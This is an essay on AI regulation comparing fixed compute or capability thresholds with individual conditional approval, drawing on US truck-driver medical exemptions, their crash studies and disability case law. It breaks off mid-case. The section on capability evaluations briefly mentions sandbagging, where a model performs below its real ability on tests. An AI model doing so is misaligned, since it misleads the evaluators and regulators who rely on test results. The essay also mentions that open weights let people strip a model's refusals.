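# Capability thresholds or case-by-case approval: two ways to restrict AI deployment

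## What the two approaches are

AI regulation consists of the laws, standards and company policies that determine which AI systems people may build and release, and on what terms. Anyone who writes these rules must decide whether to restrict a powerful AI system because of the class it belongs to, or to have somebody judge it on its own evidence and approve it on conditions. This question is much older than AI, and regulators of medicines, cars and truck drivers have each had to answer it.

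Regulators can restrict AI deployment by class, using a categorical threshold. They set a fixed line on some measure and treat everything past it the same way. Alternatively, they can use individual conditional approval, where they decide on one applicant or system at a time, approve it on stated conditions, and can later withdraw the approval.

Road law has rough versions of both approaches. Under a limit of 50 kilometres an hour, a driver doing 60 breaks the law whether the road is empty or runs past a school. Under a duty to drive safely, a court has to judge how the person drove given the road and the weather. Lawyers call the limit a rule and the duty a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes them by when their content is set, which is before people act for a rule and afterwards for a standard. An approval regime judges case by case, as a standard does, but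 it does so before the driver sets off. One example is a licence that lets someone with poor night vision drive only in daylight.

Suppose a company's new AI model is unusually good at finding security holes in software. A law with a categorical threshold might set a cutoff score on a hacking test, and every model above it would have to stay off the market or meet the same list of safety duties. Under individual conditional approval, officials would read the test results for this one model. They might let the company sell it only to vetted security firms, provided that the company reports misuse and seeks a new decision after any major change.

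*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for AI that helps institutions make decisions about people. The institution permits only the use that the evidence supports, with enforceable restrictions and monitoring, and validates the system again when the model, the patient population or the workflow changes. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) calls this approval regulation when a government does it through licences, and uses the US agencies for aviation, medicines and nuclear power as templates. A government could require approval before a company trains a model, before it publishes a finished model, or before customers can use a model that runs on the company's own computers.

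### What a regulator can measure

Nobody can measure in advance how much harm a model will do, so regulators use a proxy that is easy to measure, as eyesight is for a driver's risk of crashing. The usual proxy in AI policy is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The thresholds in current laws and proposals are so large that they are written as powers of ten. For example, 10²⁵ FLOP is ten million billion billion operations.

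Compute is an attractive measure because models have tended to become more capable as developers used more of it, and a developer can estimate the figure before training starts. But *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself only a proxy for risk, and that definitions built on nested proxies easily drift from their purpose. Some of that drift has already happened. Early thresholds mainly counted the compute used in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a mass of data. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses this as its example of a proxy going wrong, because later reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for good outputs) and the compute a model uses while answering have both become more important.

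A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, especially in fields such as cyberattack or biology, so it is a more direct measure of danger. But *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor commissioned, notes that developers can get the results only once they have built the model. The results can also mislead, because a model may perform below its real ability, which researchers call sandbagging.

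Safeguards limit what the public can get a model to do, even if the model is capable of more. They include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and controlling who has access. Anyone setting a capability threshold has to say whether safeguards count. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since rescinded, did not count them. A model with the listed dangerous abilities met the order's definition even if the developer had added technical protections against their use. A regulator who decides case by case can give credit for good safeguards, but must first find out whether they work.

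Safeguards matter much less for a model with open weights. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its output, and they are open when the developer publishes them for download. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model, retrain it and remove its refusals. No authority can recall the copies, so withdrawing approval after the weights are published doesn't stop people from using the model.

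### Which systems, and what happens to them

People arguing about thresholds often conflate which systems a regime covers with what it does to them. Bommasani and colleagues describe the design problem in regulation as deciding "which entities must comply with which obligations". Under their definition, a threshold compares a quantity with a set value, and entities above that value get more scrutiny than those below, which doesn't imply a ban.

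A model trained with slightly more than 10²⁵ FLOP could be illegal, subject to a licence or monitoring, or lawful with extra duties for its developer, depending on which rules apply. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which name numerical limits. It separates strict thresholds, above which an activity is prohibited, from regulated thresholds, above which it needs a licence or monitoring. One proposal would prohibit training above 10²⁵ FLOP, while two others would regulate training from that point and prohibit it only above 10²⁷. The European Union's AI Act also sets a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for general-purpose models, above which developers must assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026).

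Coverage need not depend on a fixed line either. The European Commission can decide that a particular model belongs with the riskiest ones even if it falls short of 10²⁵, and the model then carries the same duties. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models before release by agreement with their developers, with no statute to compel them. The combinations look like this:

| How a system comes under the regime | Ban | Standard duties | Individual review |
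|---|---|---|---|
| It crosses a fixed line | Proposed treaty limits on training compute | EU duties for general-purpose models above 10²⁵ FLOP | Proposed treaty lines above which training needs a licence |
| Somebody selects it case by case | An order to take one system off the market | The same EU duties, after a Commission decision about one model | UK testing by agreement, without a legal power to refuse |

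Most thresholds that governments and companies have adopted belong under standard duties. The three US states with laws on the most advanced models, California, New York and Illinois, built them around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes AI companies' own thresholds as triggers for deeper inspection and sometimes for stronger safeguards. The EU bans some AI outright, but it defines the banned systems by what they do, such as exploiting the vulnerabilities of elderly or disabled people, rather than by the amount of computing behind them.

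Standard duties can be specific or broad. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) contrasts a requirement to test every frontier system for dangerous capabilities under a prescribed protocol with a requirement that such systems be "safe and secure". Both apply to a whole class of systems, but under the broader one somebody must still decide what safety means for each model that crosses the threshold. The paper also describes a deliberate mixture of the two approaches, in which developers above a compute threshold must carry out extensive risk assessments, and the results determine whether further requirements apply.

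Both approaches can leave companies to judge themselves. EU law requires "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring and policing, to pass a conformity assessment before they reach the market. This resembles individual review, but *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) reports the legal scholar Ebers's criticism that providers largely certify themselves, without independent technical scrutiny. Compute thresholds have a similar weakness, since *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that regulators in the EU, the US and the UK all relied on developers' own figures. Bommasani and colleagues warn, citing an earlier AI policy in New York, that a policy may fail when companies decide for themselves whether it covers them, because most conclude that it does not.

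Individual review of the most advanced models has been rarer. The closest example is the US government's 2026 framework, which *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI…* (Conner, 2026) treats as in effect a licensing system. As of mid-October, the administration had not published the framework's text, and outsiders could not be certain which models it covered.

### Letting through the wrong system, or stopping the wrong one

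Any regime with the power to refuse will make two kinds of mistake. A false approval lets through a system or person that the regulator should have stopped, and a false refusal stops one that would have been acceptable. A compute threshold leads to both mistakes because compute is a loose proxy for danger. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a regulator who looks only above the threshold may miss smaller models with harmful abilities, and may swamp evaluators with large models that are benign. A small dangerous model counts as a false approval even though nobody approved it. Individual review goes wrong for other reasons, such as a poor test, an applicant who shows only flattering results, or an examiner with too little time.

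The harm from a false refusal depends on what happens to a model that crosses the threshold. A ban deprives the public of a useful product, whereas a duty to test and report still lets a harmless model reach its users, and the only loss is what the developer and the regulator spend on the paperwork.

Usually only mistaken approvals come to light, which gives officials a strong reason to lean towards refusal. When an approved system causes harm, there are victims and often an investigation that leads back to the approval. If a system is never deployed, nobody can identify the people it would have helped or show that it would have run for years without trouble. A fixed capability threshold makes wrongful refusals even harder to detect, because developers who know their systems exceed it mostly do not apply, leaving the regulator without even a file of rejected applications to reopen.

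This argument is weaker for AI than for most fields, for two reasons. It may be hard to trace a fraud or a break-in to the model that helped with it, so some false approvals will stay hidden too. And an AI company that is refused approval can complain publicly in a way that a truck driver usually cannot. But the company can only predict that its model would have been safe, because the refusal prevented the use that would have shown it.

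The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls a closely related problem the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers risk ineffective or unnecessary regulation if they act before strong evidence exists, and serious harm without adequate safeguards if they wait. One way to produce the evidence is to allow some of the cases that the rule would refuse, monitor them closely, and record the outcomes.

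### Why truck drivers are a useful comparison

US trucking regulators have done something close to that. Federal rules set medical standards for people who drive heavy trucks across state lines, and for years a driver who could see with only one eye failed the standard, even with a clean driving record. The government then gave some of these drivers an exemption, which is individual permission to do what a categorical rule forbids. It attached monitoring conditions, which are reports or checks required to keep the approval, and it counted crashes. AI policy has no single regime that includes the rule, the exceptions and the outcomes.

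The comparison is evidence about how such regimes behave, but it is very little evidence about how dangerous any AI model is. One difference is the number of cases. With hundreds or thousands of drivers on the road, a regulator can work out a crash rate and compare it with other drivers' rates. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, and they release too few each year for a regulator to work out a similar rate.

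Drivers also resemble one another, so the records of the last hundred one-eyed drivers are a fair guide to the next one, who will probably have years of driving experience of his own as well. AI models differ in design, in the kinds of material they handle and in how they are released, and Bommasani and colleagues found that they differ even more in capabilities and risks. A new model has no record of its own in public use, and its developer may alter it a month after approval. But copies of a single model are more alike than any two people, so a flaw in one is present in all of them at once.

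The possible harms also differ in size. A truck crash can kill several people, so a regulator who wrongly approves one driver puts a limited number of lives at risk. The company frameworks that the Frontier Model Forum describes address chemical, biological, nuclear and advanced cyber risks, where a single failure could outweigh every earlier success. Years of safe driving are good evidence about a driver, but a similar record of AI releases would be weak evidence against a disaster of that kind.

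Refusing or withdrawing approval also works differently for AI models than for drivers. A driver who loses his exemption must stop driving or break the law. Refusing one AI model may achieve little if people can already download another that does the same things, which is why researchers ask about marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. If a model has open weights, copies will keep running even after the authorities cancel its approval.

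## Truck drivers with medical exemptions and their crash records

Anyone who drives a heavy truck or bus across a US state line must meet federal medical standards, several of which are fixed cutoffs. The vision standard requires 20/40 sight in each eye, with glasses if necessary, which means reading from 20 feet what a person with normal sight can read from 40. Each eye also needs a field of view of at least 70 degrees from side to side. Other rules barred people who took insulin, failed a hearing test or had a history of epilepsy. States could still let such drivers work within their own borders, and their driving records there later became important evidence when they applied for federal exemptions.

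### The waiver study of the 1990s

In 1992 the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), which was then in charge of truck safety, began testing whether it could relax these standards without causing more accidents. According to FHWA's *Qualifications of Drivers*, the agency gave waivers to 2,686 drivers who failed the vision standard and, a year later, to 139 who took insulin, and it planned similar studies of hearing and epilepsy. Applicants needed three years' experience driving a commercial vehicle with the condition, no licence suspension in that time, and a doctor's opinion that they could drive safely. Drivers who received waivers had to report their mileage, accidents and traffic citations and show that they were still in good health.

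Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a safety group, sued FHWA, and in August 1994 the federal appeals court in Washington struck down the rule behind the vision waivers. A 1984 law allowed waivers only if they did not reduce safety at all, and FHWA had no data to show that these met the condition. The study was meant to collect that data, so FHWA needed the results before it could legally grant the waivers that would produce them. AI policymakers face much the same dilemma. FHWA abandoned the hearing and epilepsy studies. It kept the existing vision waivers until March 1996 as a monitoring programme, and checked every driver's record monthly instead of every six months.

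FHWA also had trouble recruiting volunteers for a control group, so it compared the waiver drivers with a national estimate for large trucks. By November 1995 the 2,234 vision drivers who remained in the programme had reported 510 accidents in 299 million miles, or 1.71 per million miles, compared with 2.61 nationally. The 118 remaining insulin drivers had 13 accidents, or 2.31 per million miles. The drivers reported their own mileage, but the vision group would have had to overstate it by about half to explain the whole gap.

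Selection is a better explanation for the drivers' good safety record. FHWA had chosen people with three years of safe driving, which is one of the better predictors of future safe driving, so it expected them to have a lower accident rate than the national average. It also found that people drove more safely when they knew somebody was checking. And 452 of the original vision drivers had left by November 1995, which removed their accidents from the figures, including any crash that had led FHWA to withdraw a waiver. The agency treated the project as a test of whether a waiver programme was feasible, and decided not to use the results to revise the vision standard.

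The monitoring could also have missed a large rise in accidents. FHWA would have treated the vision group as a threat to the public only if the whole 90% confidence interval around its accident rate (the range that probably contained the true rate) was above the national rate. These drivers started so far below the national rate that their accidents could have risen by half without reaching it. An AI regulator would have the same problem if it compared approved models with the average for all AI systems, because developers who pass a review are likely to be more careful than most.

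### How a driver got an exemption

Congress changed the law in 1998 to allow exemptions, and the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) took over truck safety soon afterwards. FMCSA's *Qualification of Drivers; Exemption Applications; Vision* (2016), a notice about 31 applicants, gives the test for granting an exemption. The agency must find that safety would probably be at least as high with the exemption as without it. This allows the agency to act on a prediction, whereas the court had read the older law as demanding proof. FMCSA says exemptions must also be in the public interest. Medical exemptions lasted two years, after which the driver could renew. For example, FMCSA exempted 20 drivers from the vision standard on 11 November 2016, with all 20 exemptions due to expire on 11 November 2018.

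The exemption programme for vision opened in December 1998, followed by those for insulin in 2003 and for hearing and seizures in 2013. FMCSA's *Waivers, Exemptions, and Pilot Programs* (2018), a report to Congress, sets out the criteria. Applicants for a vision exemption had to have driven a commercial vehicle safely within their state for the previous three years, for at least ten hours a week, with the same eye condition. During that time they must not have contributed to an accident, lost their licence or collected more than two ordinary moving violations in a commercial vehicle. Their condition had to be stable, and their better eye had to meet the normal standard, so the exemption covered only the weaker eye.

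FMCSA then published a short biography of each applicant and gave the public 30 days to comment. The biography of one Ohio driver on insulin included his history of severe low blood sugar, his specialist's opinion that he could drive safely, and the result of an eye exam for diabetic damage.

FMCSA set the terms of each exemption according to the risk involved. It checked the licence records of drivers with vision exemptions every quarter and revoked the exemption at once if it found a disqualifying violation. Drivers who used insulin had to send in a specialist's report every quarter and lost the exemption if they missed two in a row. Drivers with epilepsy could apply only after eight years without a seizure and two years on a stable treatment plan, and then needed a yearly letter from their doctor confirming that they had remained seizure-free. Deaf drivers could drive trucks but not carry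 passengers in a motorcoach.

In the year to September 2017, FMCSA granted 286 of 793 applications for vision exemptions, 1,045 of 1,372 for insulin, 50 of 109 for seizures, and all 140 for hearing. An evidence review for the agency had found no studies of hearing loss and crashes among commercial drivers, and no support for the idea that deaf motorists in general crash more. If a regulator approves every applicant, the fixed standard mainly delays people who will be approved anyway.

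The *Medical Exemption Program Study* (2006), which the consultancy Cambridge Systematics wrote for FMCSA, includes interviews with nine drivers in the vision programme. They complained most about delay. Those who gave a figure said they waited between six months and almost a year, and one driver could not work until his exemption came through. Several had learned of the programme only by chance, from a clerk or a friend. Safe drivers who never hear of it are false refusals that the agency's files do not record.

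### The matched study of 2016

FMCSA's most careful attempt to find out whether exempt drivers crash more is *Safety Performance of Drivers with Medical Exemptions* (November 2016). It compares drivers in all four programmes with other drivers of similar age at companies of similar size. Company size matters because large trucking firms tend to have lower crash rates, and about 45% of the vision and insulin drivers worked for firms with 20 vehicles or fewer.

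The analysts began with 1,117 drivers who had held vision exemptions throughout 2011 to 2015 and 755 who had held insulin exemptions for the same period. The hearing and seizure programmes were too new for a five-year study, so the analysts used the 218 drivers with hearing exemptions and 179 with seizure exemptions who had held them for the year to May 2016. They then searched a federal database of roadside inspections and crashes and dropped everyone without an inspection. This removed 39% of the vision group, 62% of the insulin group and more than 80% of the other two.

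For each remaining driver, they randomly drew about three control drivers from the same database, in matching proportions by age band and company size. The controls had no exemption and had at least one inspection in every year of the period.

| Exemption | Exempt drivers | Crashes per exempt driver per year | Crashes per control driver per year | Exempt drivers' crashes | Crashes expected at the control rate |
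|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | 680 | 0.0385 | 0.0282 | 131 | 96 |
| Insulin | 288 | 0.0299 | 0.0263 | 43 | 38 |
| Hearing | 35 | 0.0571 | 0.1441 | 2 | 5 |
| Seizure | 34 | 0.0294 | 0.1481 | 1 | 5 |

The last two columns give the study's rates as crash counts. The 680 vision-exempt drivers account for 3,400 driver-years over five years, and at 0.0385 crashes per driver-year that comes to 131 crashes. At the control drivers' rate there would have been 96. The 35 extra crashes amount to roughly one more per year for every hundred drivers, and the difference was statistically significant. Vision-exempt drivers crashed an estimated 37% more often than their controls, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 68% if crashes are independent events. The insulin drivers had about five more crashes than expected, which could easily be chance.

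The favorable hearing and seizure results rest on only three crashes in total. FMCSA advised caution about both, even though the seizure result was statistically significant. The control drivers in these two comparisons also apparently crashed about five times as often as those in the vision and insulin comparisons, which is odd. Dividing their rates by five gives 0.029 and 0.030, close to the rates for the other two control groups. The analysts may have counted five years of these drivers' crashes and divided by one year, though there is no mention of this in the study. If they did, the expected number of crashes in each exempt group falls from five to one, and the exempt drivers' apparent advantage disappears.

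### Why the same drivers also looked safer than average

Before matching any drivers, the analysts compared all 1,117 drivers with vision exemptions to the national fleet. The exempt drivers crashed less often, with 0.0258 crashes per driver per year compared with 0.0312 nationally.

Much of the contradiction comes from the drivers whom the analysts later dropped. Those 437 people had only 13 crashes in five years. Many probably drove very little, since people who are rarely on the road are rarely inspected, and including them lowers the group's average. The national average is also easy to beat. The control drivers, who had normal medical certificates, beat it too, at 0.0282. They had stayed in the job for five years, whereas the national fleet includes beginners and people who soon leave.

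Exempt drivers also had fewer violations at roadside inspections, averaging 1.97 per driver in the vision group and 2.49 in the control group. The difference could reflect more careful driving or fewer inspections. Only the control drivers had to have an inspection every year to be included in the study. Because it counted violations per driver, not per inspection, drivers who were inspected more often would tend to have more violations.

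The vision result also has problems, which bias it in different directions. The study counted only drivers who kept their exemptions for five full years, and FMCSA revoked exemptions for serious violations. This removed some of the worst drivers from the exempt group and made the programme look safer than it was. The control group lost some bad drivers too, because drivers who left trucking after a crash would have no later inspections, but ordinary drivers had no exemption to lose. A regulator would make the same mistake by counting incidents only for AI models that still had approval, since the average would exclude any model withdrawn after an accident.

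Nobody measured how many miles the drivers drove. The control drivers had an inspection every year, while exempt drivers may have had only one in five years, so the control drivers probably drove more. If so, the exempt drivers' extra crash risk per mile was greater than 37%.

The analysts dropped drivers without inspections, which could have exaggerated the risk because it removed hundreds of exempt drivers with no crashes. Keeping drivers who were in the database only because they had crashed would have exaggerated it more, but the analysts seem to have removed them. In all four programmes, their last cut removed exactly as many crashes as drivers (13 of each for vision), which suggests that those drivers' only record was a crash.

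The study also did not match drivers by region, type of truck or time of day, and the crash data do not record who was at fault. Vision-exempt drivers probably crashed somewhat more often than similar drivers, but it is still unknown whether their eyesight was the reason.

Ten years earlier, Cambridge Systematics had found a more favourable result. It compared about 1,100 vision-exempt drivers with nearly 9,800 others of similar ages. The exempt drivers averaged 0.072 reported collisions each after acceptance into the programme, against 0.093 in the control group. Because exempt drivers had needed a good record to qualify, the fairer comparison is with control drivers who had no collisions in the previous three years. Those drivers averaged 0.089, so most of the gap remained. But Cambridge Systematics had no usable mileage data either, and the difference in total collisions was not statistically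 significant at the usual level.

The exempt drivers' advantage also shrank once they were in the programme. Control drivers had about three times as many collisions as exempt drivers before acceptance, but only about one and a half times as many afterwards. Cambridge Systematics suspected that this was because exempt drivers covered more miles once they could cross state lines. A simpler possible explanation is that some drivers chosen for a clean three-year record had just been lucky, and their collision rate later rose to its usual level.

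The consultants could not study refused applicants. Their files were too poor to use, and they were not driving across state lines, so they had no crash record to examine. The rate of false refusals, which is half of what anyone would need to judge the programme, is therefore unknown. The interviews support FHWA's earlier point about monitoring. One driver said that he thought about the programme all the time because he could not risk a single ticket, and another planned his routes to avoid heavy traffic. The crash rates in the programme are for drivers who had passed a strict selection and knew that a mistake could end their careers.

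### Whether the eyesight standard tracks crashes

Eyesight is only a proxy for crash risk, and FMCSA paid researchers at the University of Alabama to find out how good a proxy it is. *Examining the FMCSA Vision Standard for Commercial Motor Vehicle (CMV) Drivers* (Ball, Heaton et al., 2019) linked the medical examinations of about 133,000 drivers at six trucking companies to their later crashes. Drivers whose better eye fell short of 20/40 had 1.87 collisions per 100 driver-years, compared with 1.68 for the rest, so the cut-off tracks crash risk, but only weakly.

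Drivers whose weaker eye was worse than 20/40 had almost exactly the same collision rate as other drivers (a ratio of 0.99). The 391 drivers with sight in only one eye had a rate 20% lower than the others, but they had just 26 crashes, and the difference was not significant. The vision exemption therefore waived the requirement for the weaker eye, which had no apparent connection with crashes, and kept the part of the standard that appeared connected with them.

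This is hard to reconcile with the 37% excess in FMCSA's own study. One sample came from six companies, while nearly half the drivers in the other worked for very small ones. Many drivers with a weak second eye in the Alabama data may also have had only mild sight loss, whereas many exemption holders were blind or nearly blind in one eye. Neither study had data on mileage or fault.

Results for small groups can also reverse from one analysis to the next. In *Detailed Evaluation of Vision and Safety Letter Report*, a draft of the same research, Ball, McGwin and Owsley (2018) found that drivers who failed the colour test crashed 1.39 times as often as those who passed. In the final version, which used a smaller sample, they crashed 0.85 times as often. Only about 200 drivers had failed the test. The draft also identified 53 drivers with vision waivers, one of whom had a collision, and the researchers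 rightly declined to judge the exemption programme on that basis.

Other tests may predict crashes better than the eye chart. Ball and colleagues' review of earlier studies found stronger links with crashes for contrast sensitivity, the ability to pick out an object from a similar background, and for a test of how quickly a person takes in a scene. But most of that research was on ordinary motorists, and nobody had tried either measure on a large group of truck drivers. Regulators have kept using the eye chart, much as AI laws have kept using training compute, because it is inexpensive to use and everyone already has the numbers.

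Evidence from Utah suggests that restrictions reduce medical risk without removing it. Since 1979 the state has limited the licences of ordinary drivers with medical conditions according to how well they function. A report for NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, compared these drivers' records from 1992 to 1996 with those of drivers of the same sex and age group in the same county. *Evaluating the crash and citation rates of Utah drivers* (2002) is the journal version. The researchers concluded that the programme did not fully offset the effects of medical conditions on driving, and identified groups whose risk was still higher than the general public's. A state can accept that extra risk to let people drive, but FMCSA could not, because its exemptions had to be at least as safe as the rule they replaced.

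### How the exemptions became general rules

By June 2016 FMCSA had 2,935 drivers with insulin exemptions and 2,590 with vision exemptions, and it had to publish and decide each case separately. In September 2018 it changed the insulin rule so that it no longer decides those cases. According to FMCSA's *Medical Qualification Requirements* (2022), the clinician who prescribes the insulin now confirms that the driver's treatment is stable and the diabetes is under control, and a certified medical examiner can then pass the driver as fit for up to 12 months.

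The vision standard changed in the same way in March 2022. Drivers now qualify if their better eye has at least 20/40 acuity and a 70-degree field of vision, they can recognise traffic-light colours, their condition is stable, and they have had time to adapt to it. The agency's medical advisers wanted a 120-degree field of vision. An eye specialist examines the drivers every year, and a medical examiner decides whether they qualify. Most drivers qualifying for the first time under this standard must also pass a road test with their employer, which replaces the earlier requirement of three years of driving within one state.

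FMCSA (2022) justified the change mainly by arguing that drivers in the waiver and exemption programmes had been at least as safe as commercial drivers in general. It also said that the old system kept out people in states that issued no vision waivers, because they could not legally gain the three years' experience, and that Congress had told the agency to let trained examiners judge drivers' health.

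The agency estimated the savings at about $1.6 million a year. Ending the vision programme saves the government $1.5 million of that, or about $760 for each of the 1,967 people who then held exemptions. It also removes 2,236 hours of paperwork a year, though the new eye form adds back 619 hours. These figures are small because they cover only forms and officials' time and leave out the wages a driver loses while waiting most of a year for permission to work.

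Of the 65 people and organisations that commented on the proposal, 45 supported it and 20 opposed it. No safety organisation commented, although one had forced an end to the original waivers. The most serious objections came from the American College of Occupational and Environmental Medicine and the American Trucking Associations, the industry's main lobby. The doctors pointed out that exempt drivers were a selected, motivated and closely watched group, so their results might not hold for other drivers. The trucking lobby accepted that the exemption programme had done no harm, but objected to using its data to justify a rule that lacked its safeguards, such as the requirements for three years' experience and a clean driving record.

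FMCSA replied that it had excluded unsafe drivers to isolate the effect of poor eyesight, and that any harm would have shown up in 30 years of experience. Neither answer is convincing. Excluding unsafe drivers isolates the effect of eyesight only if the comparison group was selected the same way, and the national average was not. The harm could also have gone unnoticed. If the 2016 estimate is right, 1,967 exempt drivers have about 20 extra crashes a year, too few to detect without a control group in a country where trucks and buses have more than 140,000.

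FMCSA dismissed the 2016 result because the study covered a limited period and did not record who was at fault. But fault was not recorded for the control drivers' crashes either, so its absence explains the gap only if exempt drivers were at fault in a smaller share of their crashes. The favourable comparisons with the national fleet also lack data on fault. FMCSA also cited experience from the 1990s waiver study, which FHWA had ruled out as a basis for changing the vision standard.

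The rule may still be sensible. The Alabama data don't suggest that a weak second eye is dangerous, and a yearly visit to an eye specialist is a stricter check than the basic eye test that other drivers take every two years. The rule also has to meet an easier legal test than the exemptions did. An exemption had to be expected to provide at least as much safety as before, while a general medical standard only has to ensure that drivers are fit enough to operate their vehicles safely. A rule that led to one extra crash per hundred drivers each year might meet the test for a medical standard but fail the one for exemptions.

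In 2022, deaf drivers and people with a history of seizures were still applying individually for exemptions. FMCSA had only a few hundred cases involving these two conditions. It had written general rules for two other conditions, where it had thousands of cases. Advanced AI models are fewer and less alike than these drivers, so an AI regulator could wait a long time before it had enough similar cases to turn its individual decisions into a general rule.

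## When courts require an individual assessment

FMCSA assessed drivers individually because Congress had allowed it to grant exemptions. Other people excluded from a job or licence by a medical rule went to court, arguing that the rule was unlawful because it judged them by their diagnosis. Judges in the United States, Canada and the European Union have therefore had to decide what evidence justifies excluding everyone with a condition, and when an employer or licensing authority must assess the individual instead.

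### A teacher with tuberculosis

Gene Arline taught elementary school in Nassau County, Florida, from 1966 to 1979. She had been in hospital with tuberculosis in 1957, and the disease then stayed in remission for 20 years. In 1977 and 1978 three tests showed that it was active again. The school board dismissed her, saying that the tuberculosis kept coming back and that she had done nothing wrong. Arline sued under the Rehabilitation Act of 1973, which forbids federally funded programmes from excluding an "otherwise qualified" person solely because of a handicap.

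The school board argued that it had dismissed Arline because she endangered other people, which it considered separate from any handicap. In *School Board of Nassau County v. Arline* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected that distinction by seven votes to two, because the danger and the handicap came from the same disease. The majority accepted that some people with contagious diseases seriously threaten others. But it reasoned that excluding everyone with such a disease from the law's protection would deny them all the chance to have their own cases judged on medical evidence. The justices were especially wary because contagion frightens people. Even patients with cancer and epilepsy had faced discrimination from people who thought these conditions might be contagious.

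The Court told trial judges to establish four facts about the risk, using a list from the American Medical Association's brief:

- how the disease spreads
- how long the person will be infectious
- how badly it could harm others
- how likely it is to spread and cause that harm

Judges should normally defer to public health officials on these points, and then ask whether the employer could reasonably accommodate the employee. The Supreme Court could not answer these questions in Arline's case because the trial judge had not established whether she was contagious when she lost her job. The Court sent the case back for that assessment, so Arline had not yet won her job back.

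Congress adopted this approach in the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) of 1990. An employer may turn away anyone who poses a "direct threat", meaning a significant risk to the health or safety of others that no reasonable accommodation can eliminate. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the Act's employment provisions, then wrote a more detailed test. Taylor and Silver (2018) explain in *Direct Threat under the ADA* that the EEOC looks for a significant risk of substantial harm. A worker with epilepsy may be very likely to have a seizure at work, but he is not a direct threat if the seizure would not seriously hurt anyone.

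The employer has to assess whether this person can do the job safely now, using current medical knowledge or the best objective evidence available. It must consider how long the risk will last, how severe and how likely the harm is, how soon it could happen, and whether different equipment or duties would reduce the risk enough. If they would, the employer cannot refuse because of the original danger.

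US courts disagree about who has the burden of proof. According to Taylor and Silver, three federal appeals courts put it on the employer and one puts it on the worker. In another court, the burden depends on whether safety is part of the job's essential functions. When evidence is scarce, the side with the burden usually loses, so who bears it can matter more than the four factors. Any AI licensing law would also have to assign the burden of proof.

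### Rules that cover everyone in a job

The direct-threat test suits an employer worried about one worker. It is harder to apply to a general safety rule, which an employer writes before knowing whom it will exclude. Exxon adopted such a rule after its tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in 1989. People suspected that the chief officer's alcoholism, for which he had once been treated, had contributed. The rule permanently barred anyone who had ever been treated for substance abuse from safety-sensitive jobs with little supervision, which made up about a tenth of Exxon's positions. The EEOC sued, alleging that Exxon had demoted people whose treatment was decades in the past, and argued that the company must prove each of them a direct threat.

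In *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. Exxon Corp.* (2000), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that an employer may defend a general safety rule as a "business necessity" with evidence about the rule rather than about each worker. A judge must weigh the probability of an accident against the size of the harm to decide whether the rule is necessary. The court gave the example of a nuclear reactor, where a chance of failure that would be tolerable in an ordinary job might be intolerable. By the same reasoning, a relapse rate that would not justify barring a recovering alcoholic from a warehouse might justify barring him from the bridge of an oil tanker. The court sent the case back without deciding whether Exxon's rule met this test.

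A year later the parcel company UPS had to defend its rule that every driver meet the federal hearing standard, even though the standard applied only to vehicles over 10,000 pounds. Jana Morton, a UPS warehouse worker, had applied to become a delivery driver. She passed the driving and written tests but was too deaf to meet the standard. She offered to drive only the lighter vans, but UPS refused because of its rule.

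In *Morton v. United Parcel Service* (2001), the Ninth Circuit said that UPS could justify its rule by showing either that substantially all deaf drivers had a higher risk of accidents or that there was no practical way to tell which of them did. UPS had never studied the question. Its expert cited two studies in which deaf men had about 1.8 times as many car accidents as other men, but the studies found no difference among women. The figure for men is also an average, so a minority of bad drivers could account for it while the rest drive as safely as hearing men. Nobody had examined whether a person's driving record, degree of hearing loss or extra training could separate the riskier deaf drivers from the rest.

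The court left UPS a way to win at trial. A rule that excluded some safe drivers might still be lawful if evidence was so hard to obtain that nobody could identify the risk factors.

In *Bates v. United Parcel Service* (2007), a class action by deaf UPS workers, fifteen judges of the Ninth Circuit reconsidered the court's two-way test from *Morton*. They decided that it had no basis in the wording of the ADA and replaced it with a two-step test. An applicant must first prove that he can drive a UPS van safely. UPS must then show that the hearing test accurately measures the ability to do the job, that it substantially promotes the company's needs, and that no reasonable accommodation would solve the problem. If a test excludes only disabled people, the employer must show a significant correlation between passing it and doing the job well.

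This was easier for UPS than proving that nearly all deaf drivers were dangerous, but UPS still had to produce the evidence. The Ninth Circuit also said that an employer may choose drivers to preserve its workforce's overall safety record, so deaf applicants were not entitled to a lower safety standard. The court cancelled the trial judge's order against UPS and sent the case back. Years later, FMCSA's hearing exemptions let deaf people drive even the heavier trucks.

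### Standards that the government wrote

UPS's case was weak partly because it had applied a federal rule to vehicles that the rule did not cover. These vehicles made up about 9% of its fleet, and the government had rejected UPS's suggestion to regulate them. An employer that applies a federal standard only where the law requires it has a much easier case, and Hallie Kirkingburg lost his suit against one such employer.

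Kirkingburg had been driving for more than ten years when the grocery chain Albertsons hired him as a truck driver in 1990. He had only 20/200 vision in his left eye, but a doctor wrongly certified that he met the federal standard. Another doctor noticed the error in 1992 and told him to apply for one of FHWA's new waivers. Albertsons fired him for failing the standard and refused to rehire him in 1993, when he had the waiver.

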